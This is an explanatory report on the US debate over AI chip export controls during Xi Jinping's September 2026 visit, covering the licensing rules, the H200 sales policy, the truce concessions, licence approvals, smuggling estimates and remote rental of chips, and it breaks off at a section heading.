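# Washington's debate over AI export controls during Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit

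## What US export controls on AI chips were in force when Xi arrived?

Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, his third meeting with President Donald Trump since Trump returned to office. The main subjects were trade, AI, critical minerals and the war in Iran (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump welcomes Xi to Washington for high-stakes US-China summit*). The day Xi arrived, Senate Democrats Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about export controls, the US rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. They wanted votes on bills that would further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away" existing limits. The White House replied that it ran "the most rigorous export control regime in modern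 history" (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*). The dispute was about how much American technology China should get and whether Congress or the president should decide.

### How a chip gets a licence

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad power over "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military applications. In practice, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most export controls. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), defines exports to include both shipping an item abroad and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The same powers cover later shipments from one foreign country to another and changes of user within a country, so a chip can stay under American rules long after its first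 sale.

An exporter first determines which entry on the Commerce Department's control list covers a chip. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in those operations. The H200, an older AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Nvidia's more advanced B200 reaches about 36,000. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest entry. Weaker chips can also fall under it if they have enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, which BIS calls performance density. Without this second test, a buyer could get round the limit by using many small, efficient chips.

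Licence requirements also depend on the chip's destination and buyer. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, which belongs to Country Group D:5, the regulators' name for countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023, they have also needed one to send these chips to a subsidiary in a third country if the company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and institutions that it regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sales to anyone on it face further licence requirements.

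BIS then decides, with other departments such as Defense, State and Energy taking part. It either considers the application on its merits, which is called "case-by-case review", or applies a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses the application unless something unusual justifies approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve individual cases under a presumption of denial.

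Most of the argument about the H200 concerns a change from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made that change in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It applies to exports to buyers in China and Macau of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits, but Nvidia's B200 does not. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere, so a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s going to a data centre in Shanghai but would face a presumption of denial for the same chips going to one in Jakarta.

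Anyone who skips these steps risks prosecution. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The civil maximum, as of January 2025, was $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can also bar offenders from exporting. For a large company, the limit based on transaction value matters most. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, and its Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports of equipment to China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) described the settlement as BIS's second-largest penalty ever. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that a "knowledge" standard limits a seller's liability for what ultimately happens to its goods, which is important when a chip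 passes through several resellers.

### What Commerce can change by itself

Almost all of these controls are regulations, which BIS can rewrite quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the 2018 act has no expiry date. The act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments, and the January 2026 rule on the H200 took effect the day it was published. BIS can restrict some sales without publishing a rule, because the act lets it tell an individual company that a particular sale now needs a licence. It did this to the makers of chip-design software in spring 2025 and withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms.

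Schumer therefore had solid legal grounds for saying that the president "could take action today". Trump needed no new statute to tighten the chip rules, add companies to the Entity List or refuse every pending application. But his administration or a later one could reverse those steps. Only Congress can prevent officials from weakening a BIS rule, by statute, and the Congressional Research Service listed writing the post-2022 rules into law among legislators' options.

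The act also forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When the administration arranged in 2025 to take a share of the proceeds from licensed chip sales, the Congressional Research Service flagged both provisions as possible obstacles and suggested that Congress could prohibit or authorise such arrangements. It did not say that the arrangement was illegal, since the terms were still emerging.

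### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Until 2022 Washington mostly targeted named Chinese companies, above all Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security released the first controls on advanced AI chips as a class, as it recounts in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls covered Nvidia's two leading AI chips at the time, the A100 and the H100. The same package restricted machines for making advanced chips, on the reasoning that a ban on chips achieves little if China can build its own.

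Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with a slower link between chips, cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. This put them just under the threshold, so Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by measuring processing performance and performance density instead of relying on link speed. The change took effect in November. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had fewer computing cores than the H100 but fast memory, making it better suited to running finished AI models than to training new ones. The H20 remained on sale in China for the rest of Joe Biden's presidency.

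These sales are behind the White House's complaint, on the day of the news conference, that Biden's officials "freely let critical technologies flow overseas". The complaint is partly right, because for about thirteen months Nvidia lawfully sold China chips that differed from the forbidden ones mainly in how fast they exchanged data with each other. But "freely" is an overstatement. BIS later restricted both chips, and the H20 that replaced them has a TPP of roughly 2,400, against the H200's 16,000. The Trump administration therefore licensed a chip with far more raw processing power than the one Biden left on the market. It did attach conditions to the licences, whereas Nvidia had sold the H20 without any.

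Controls kept widening until Biden's last week in office. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, along with more chipmaking tools and 140 Chinese or China-linked organisations for the Entity List. Then, on 15 January 2025, it published the most ambitious measure of the whole period, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule. It would have sorted the entire world into three tiers:

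- The United States and 18 close partners needed no licence.
- Most other countries faced a cap on the total computing power that a company could send to each, with an easier route for data centres that BIS had approved in advance.
- China, Russia and North Korea, among others, stayed under a presumption of denial.

The rule was meant to stop China from getting computing power through third countries, either by buying chips there or by renting time on them. It also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, for the most powerful models whose developers keep the weights private.

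Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It had not issued a replacement by the time Xi arrived. The rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

For about twelve months, that half-repeal left companies unsure about one of the main barriers to China's buying chips through its foreign subsidiaries. When BIS wrote the diffusion rule, it moved the 2023 requirement about Chinese-owned companies abroad into the new worldwide section. Once it stopped enforcing that section, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)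 traced the doubt to the previous year's announcement. BIS did not confirm that the requirement still applied until 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It also told genuine data-centre operators in the guidance that they need not stop using chips they already had.

The administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in spring 2025, which halted sales, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The January rule followed, and BIS granted licences in May 2026.

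### The truce and the affiliates rule

Export controls can also be traded in negotiations. The clearest case is the affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025. BIS's blacklist covers the companies it names, so a listed company could avoid the restrictions by doing business through an unlisted firm. To prevent this, the rule would automatically extend the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, directly or through a chain of ownership. Stakes are added together, so a supplier owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered even if it was not itself listed.

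The rule would not have stopped every evasion. Huawei sold its Honor phone business outright to a government-backed consortium in 2020, and a test that counts shares held by listed owners might well not have covered Honor after the sale. Still, the rule made every exporter responsible for finding out who owned whom, and it threatened very many Chinese firms at once.

The affiliates rule was in force for only six weeks. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, whose supply it dominates. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a one-year truce. The White House published the terms in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). China promised to suspend the new rare-earth controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.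 It also promised to drop its investigations of American chip companies, curb exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years. The United States agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026, and suspend the affiliates rule for a year.

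The suspension was broader than a concession to China required. It applied to affiliates of listed companies in all countries, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the restrictions to return on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted again. In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, the lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) advised companies to use the interval to find out who really owned their customers. The deadline was less than seven weeks away when Xi landed. That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension of the truce to 10 January, according to the AFP report *Xi Jinping arrives in US to personal Trump welcome* (2026).

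The suspension of the affiliates rule largely bears out Schumer's charge. The White House listed the suspension among American concessions, next to tariffs, and according to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials had already complained that bargaining over security controls broke with past American practice. A defender could reply that the government temporarily gave up a six-week-old rule in return for relief from limits on mineral supplies that could have shut American factories.

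The published terms of the truce contain no promise to sell China any AI chip, and the H200 announcement came more than five weeks later. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration*, a critical commentary from that December, linked the two events and argued that Xi left Busan knowing that export controls were up for negotiation "if the price is right". That is a fairly natural inference from the timing and from Trump's remarks about Nvidia, but nobody has produced a text showing that the H200 was offered in exchange for anything.

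### What could lawfully go to China

By September 2026 finished chips were the most tightly regulated part of the trade. The rules for chipmaking equipment were less uniform. BIS controlled exports of the most advanced tools to all of China and restricted others according to the buyer or the purpose, but a lot of older machinery could still go to companies outside the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service counted $4.2 billion of direct American equipment exports to China in 2024, down from $6.8 billion in 2021. It also noted that ChangXin Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory maker, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American tools.

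Rented computing power was the least settled area. When a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre abroad, no chip enters China. The diffusion rule would have dealt with this, but it was not being enforced, and BIS did not introduce a specific control until November.

| Item | Could it lawfully go to China in September 2026? | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| B200-class chips | In practice, no | Licence required, with a presumption of denial; the same for Chinese-owned companies abroad |
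| H200-class chips | Yes, with a licence | Case-by-case review and conditions for buyers in China; presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere |
| Chipmaking equipment | Some of it | Licence required for the most advanced tools and for restricted buyers or uses; many older tools open to other buyers |
| Rented computing power | Generally, yes | No specific licence rule for data centres serving Chinese customers; H200 buyers had to screen their remote users |

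## Why did the Trump administration allow some chip sales to China?

Trump's officials wanted to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, but they believed that sending no American chips at all would help Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, win customers there. Trump had declined to sell China chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Officials saw Nvidia's older H200 as a compromise, a person familiar with the matter said in a news report carried by LexisNexis.

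### The argument over older chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued along similar lines. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that export controls encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives and shut American firms out of the market. This matters largely because engineers who have written programs for Nvidia's chips must rework them before they run well on Huawei's, so a Chinese company that keeps buying from Nvidia has less reason to switch. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the official version of the argument in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

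Trump also said the government's 25% share of the sales would benefit taxpayers, and he expected the sales to support American jobs and manufacturing.

Critics answered that China was short of computing power and that the H200 would supply it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China's top AI firms wanted the chips, especially for work where domestic ones "still offer no real substitute". Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in the same forum that the sales could speed up parts of China's AI industry.

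The H200's age is a limited safeguard, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Nine H200s match four B200s in total processing performance, a measure BIS uses. The larger cluster needs more electricity and engineering work, but a well-funded company can often manage both.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's supply. If Huawei could make enough chips for every Chinese customer, each American sale would take business from it, as the administration hoped. If Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, an H200 just gives China more computing power. Lee's account of Chinese firms short of computing power suggests the second case was closer to the truth in 2026, at least for the most demanding work. The administration's argument is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese factories are expanding and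 the habits engineers form now could affect which chips they choose later.

Keeping customers dependent also requires a reliable supply. A Just Security commentary argued that banning the H20 and then allowing it again in 2025 had given customers every reason to build relationships with Huawei. It objected to making access to advanced chips depend on trade concessions, but said that banning weaker chips designed to comply with the rules might be counterproductive.

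### The announcement, the rule and the 25%

Trump announced the decision on his platform Truth Social on 8 December 2025. He wrote that he had told Xi that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and that Xi had "responded positively". He excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. According to DW, he said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. He gave no limit on the number of chips and no detailed conditions.

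Trump also wrote that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". The bans on licence fees and export taxes made this legally awkward. According to DW, a White House spokesperson said the payment would be an import tax. The chips are made in Taiwan and would enter the United States for a security review before going on to China.

On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X (White House fact sheet, 2026). The tariff covers imports not intended for use in the United States (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026).

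The BIS rule published the next day does not itself require payment, but it makes the detour through the United States necessary. BIS reviews applications case by case only for chips that are exported from American territory after testing in an American laboratory. If Nvidia applied to send an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would still presume denial. A seller who wants a realistic chance of a licence therefore has to import the chip first and pay the tariff. This arrangement does not literally violate either prohibition, though a court might still ask whether a tariff on goods passing through the country is really an export tax.

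The Bureau of Industry and Security attached these main conditions to case-by-case review:

- **American supply.** The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received since it first went on sale.
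- **Buyers and uses.** Military users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List may neither receive the chips nor use them remotely.
- **Rented computing power.** The exporter must list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A buyer that rents out its chips may not pass model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm each shipment's specifications, although it may test a sample.

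The limit of half of American sales is looser than it sounds because it counts all sales since the chip's launch, so an older, popular chip starts with a large allowance. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s to American users, for example, it could sell a million to China. The rules on users depend heavily on information from the Chinese buyer, which describes its own customer screening and names its remote users. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it thought appropriate.

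### Who received licences

Reports of the first approvals came out during Trump's visit to Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies. They included the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and distributors and server companies such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s, directly from Nvidia or through a distributor. Together, ten buyers could purchase up to about 750,000 chips, equal in raw processing performance to roughly 330,000 B200s.

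Washington had licensed enough chips for sale to China to fill seven of Europe's planned "AI gigafactories", although the European sites would probably use newer chips. The European Commission is seeking bids for up to seven of these sites, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

The official total turned out to be higher. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licence records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Inquisitr's *House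 panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, twice the limit reported in May. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

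The committee said all four companies were on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list is separate from BIS's Entity List, and Inquisitr noted that the Defense Department added some buyers only after they had their licences. Even so, the Commerce Department was approving AI chips for companies that the Defense Department associated with China's military, or soon would.

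### Why Beijing held back

China can still block chips that Washington has licensed for sale. On the day BIS issued its rule, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). As he left Beijing in May, Trump said China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to" and because "they want to develop their own".

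Chinese policymakers had several reasons to be cautious about the sales. The Fudan University commentary argued that accepting the 25% charge would let Washington profit from China's computing infrastructure and would recognise its authority over the supply chain. The commentary mistakenly attributed the charge to the BIS rule, but the objection applies equally to a tariff. The chips also had to pass through an American laboratory, which raised fears that someone could tamper with them or install a back door. Chinese designers were also gaining market share at home, with more than 41% of domestic AI chip shipments in 2025, and Beijing did not want them to lose it.

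Lee described an argument inside the Chinese government between officials who worried about security and those who wanted faster development. The security camp would accept American chips only temporarily, while China built its own industry. If that camp prevails, the administration's plan could fail, because China would get extra computing power during a shortage and then drop Nvidia once domestic chips were good enough.

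In August Beijing let in some Nvidia H200 chips. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, said ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in recent weeks. Chinese authorities were approving imports case by case, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant keeping those chips in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them.

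Less than a week before Xi's visit, Stan wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips. Given the August deliveries, Stan probably meant that customs was stopping most of them.

### How many chips China bought

On 14 July, Kessler gave Congress the first official account of Nvidia's H200 shipments to China. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

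Nvidia's accounts supported him. H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of the $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter to 26 July, so they came to less than $890 million. Nvidia does not publish a price for the H200, but if each chip sold for $30,000, which is a reasonable assumption, that would be fewer than 30,000 chips.

Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the next quarter, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. That was still only about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips to China.

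| Measure | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by exporters | 3.4 million | House committee records |
| Approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 | House committee records, covering Nvidia and AMD |
| Ceiling implied by the May reports | About 750,000 | Ten buyers at 75,000 each |
| Sold in the quarter to 26 July | Fewer than 30,000 | Less than $890 million at $30,000 per chip |
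| Sold in the following quarter | About 80,000 | $2.4 billion at $30,000 per chip |

By late July, Nvidia had sold at most about 4% of the 750,000 chips in the ceiling. That maximum would be nearly 5% at a price of $25,000 per chip and about 3% at $40,000. Sales over the two quarters totaled at most about 110,000 chips, or roughly an eighth of the official approvals.

These figures weaken the financial argument for the policy. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government would have collected less than $225 million on the first quarter's sales and about $600 million on the second's. It would have collected more than $5 billion if Chinese companies had bought all 750,000 chips. Meanwhile, Nvidia was growing very fast without China. Its data-centre revenue in the July quarter was more than double that of a year earlier, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue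 from sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

The critics' worst case had not happened by September either. A few tens of thousands of H200s would be valuable to a single Chinese laboratory, but they could not change the overall balance of computing power. Most of the risk came from the unused licences, because Beijing could let more chips in at any time.

### Huang's access to Trump

Roll Call reported that Trump had developed a personal relationship with Huang, who had long lobbied the White House to undo Biden-era limits on sales to China. Between the Busan meeting and the H200 decision, Trump suggested that Nvidia would talk directly to Chinese officials while Washington acted as "referee".

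Huang also joined the Beijing trip in May. The White House had left him off its first list of 16 business leaders, but he boarded the presidential plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska. Nvidia sources told the Chinese financial outlet Caixin and other media that this had been arranged two days earlier. It is unclear what his presence achieved. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion" at the meeting. Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said it had and that "something could happen on that".

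Huang had unusual access, and the administration adopted much of his argument, but this record does not show that he dictated the policy. Trump kept refusing to sell Blackwell chips, and concern about Huawei gave officials their own reason to allow H200 sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the same distinction after the May meeting, saying it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could reverse engineer it.

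### Was the regime the "most rigorous" in modern history?

White House spokesman Kush Desai made that claim in an emailed statement on 23 September, replying to Schumer's charge that Trump had bargained the controls away. He added that the administration "remains committed to America's national and economic security".

Some of the record supports him. The administration kept the presumption of denial for Blackwell chips, including those bound for Chinese-owned companies abroad. It also put conditions on H200 sales and penalised Applied Materials heavily. Kessler told the July hearing that it was important to enforce the restrictions on Chinese companies already on the list.

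But the administration had also relaxed the rules. The January rule made it possible to sell China chips far more powerful than the H20. Officials had suspended the affiliates rule and stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule, and Kessler told the committee that he did not think the diffusion rule was "worth replacing". On 10 July the administration made it easier to export Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates.

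The Commerce Department had also stopped adding Chinese companies to the Entity List. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that it had added none since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. According to AsiaOne, Reuters had reported in June, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the department was holding off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies. The department reportedly wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

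Republicans had complaints too. Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why the department's May guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, an answer Huizenga called "unacceptable".

Two news reports also raise doubts about how carefully officials reviewed the H200 applications. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, to assemble H200 servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The first report relies on unnamed sources and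 the second concerns one licensee, so neither proves that reviews were generally lax. But they suggest that the long list of conditions did not guarantee a thorough check of each buyer.

Desai's claim is therefore hard to defend. The administration could fairly say it demanded more paperwork for each chip than its predecessor had. But it also allowed China to buy more powerful chips and dropped or suspended two of its broadest restrictions. The small number of H200s in China by September isn't evidence of American rigour either, because the Commerce Department had approved hundreds of thousands and Chinese officials had kept most of them out.

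## How were Chinese companies getting restricted American AI technology?

Some Chinese buyers got Nvidia's best chips from smugglers, which was illegal. Others rented the same chips in foreign data centres, sometimes with a Chinese-linked American company supplying the servers. US rules mostly allowed this in September 2026. Washington also accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models by sending them millions of requests. Copying models this way broke their makers' terms of use, but no export rule clearly covered it.

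### Smuggling through third countries

Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country other than the one its export was approved for. To divert Nvidia's B200 chips, a company in Southeast Asia often orders servers containing them as if for its own data centre, and brokers then take the servers to China. Knowingly diverting a chip without a licence breaks US law, even if the chip was already abroad. Selling the chips within China is legal under Chinese law, and dealers advertise them online.

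The largest prosecution described in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that could neither store nor use them. Most of the servers then allegedly went to China through brokers. Prosecutors traced only $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, thinks about half the chips in the case were B200s.

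Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. It is 90% confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The H100 and H200 have the same raw processing performance, so it would also be at least six times the computing power of the H200s that Nvidia lawfully sold to China over two quarters of 2026.

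Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment affects the estimate most. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of the trade, so every 100,000 chips they find would imply 400,000 in total. At a detection rate of 80% the total would be 125,000, and at 10% it would be a million. There is little direct evidence for any of these rates, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

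For its second method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China, which it put at between 38 and 150 for 2024, by each dealer's yearly sales, which could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The central estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method, and Epoch AI combined the two estimates.

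The two results are fairly close but not independent, because both draw on some of the same chips and news reports. The dealer method also follows earlier work by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), whose researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then used the CNAS estimate for 2024 as the starting point for his own.

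| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions that Epoch AI counted. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly had far fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. If the missing chips turned up in a warehouse outside China, Epoch AI's count would fall by about 40%.

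Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but customs figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

The shipments researchers can document individually are tiny by comparison. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and said its totals almost certainly understated the trade.

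*AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne the week before Xi's visit, called the scale of smuggling unknown. That is fair, given how wide the estimated ranges are. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, smuggling was a useful extra source of AI computing power for China, and at the high end it supplied most of the country's total. The evidence for a large trade is still strong, and many of the allegations would have to be false for the true figure to be only a few thousand chips.

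### What Nvidia says

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said in a statement reported by Asia Times that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to follow the export rules. Nvidia has also said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, according to Roll Call.

In an investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified restricted Nvidia chips and servers that would contain them. Some of the organisations in those documents were on the US Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* counted contracts that Nvidia's Chinese partners had won from blacklisted organisations, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors and buyers not named in the records.

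Nvidia's statement could still be literally true. A procurement document does not prove that anyone delivered a chip, and a contract with one of Nvidia's partners may have been for something else. Even if a military laboratory did get the chips, it could have bought them from a middleman, so the statement does not establish whether Chinese military researchers use Nvidia chips.

### Renting chips abroad

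A Chinese company could avoid smugglers by using remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre over the internet. For example, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could generally import B200 chips without a licence, because BIS was not enforcing the AI diffusion rule. It could then rent the chips to a customer in Beijing, who would send data and code and get back a trained model while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

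American export law did not clearly cover renting computing power remotely. The Export Control Reform Act applies to exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* reports that BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009, based on the same definitions in earlier law, that remote computing was not an export. The post objects to the word "loophole" because restricting remote access would mean abandoning a longstanding policy. BIS still did not treat cloud services as exports in early 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

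Ordinary commercial use of advanced chips through remote access was mostly unregulated, but there were exceptions. BIS (2025) warned that giving someone access to advanced chips to train AI models might require a licence if the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China. Companies applying to export H200s also had to name certain remote users. So Republican Senator Dave McCormick was right about ordinary commercial use, but he went slightly too far when he said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access.

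In March, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was reportedly planning to rent about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The chips were worth about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which relied on a Wall Street Journal report. They would have the raw processing performance of about 81,000 H200s, roughly eight times that of the 10,000 or so H200s ByteDance had received in China by August.

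For Washington, renting is less risky than smuggling in one respect, because the chips stay with a known operator outside China. The American government can put pressure on that operator or change the rules later, but it has much less influence over a chip in a Chinese laboratory. Renting still lets a Chinese customer train a model on chips it could not lawfully import, and the customer keeps the model when the rental ends.

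### The case of Aivres

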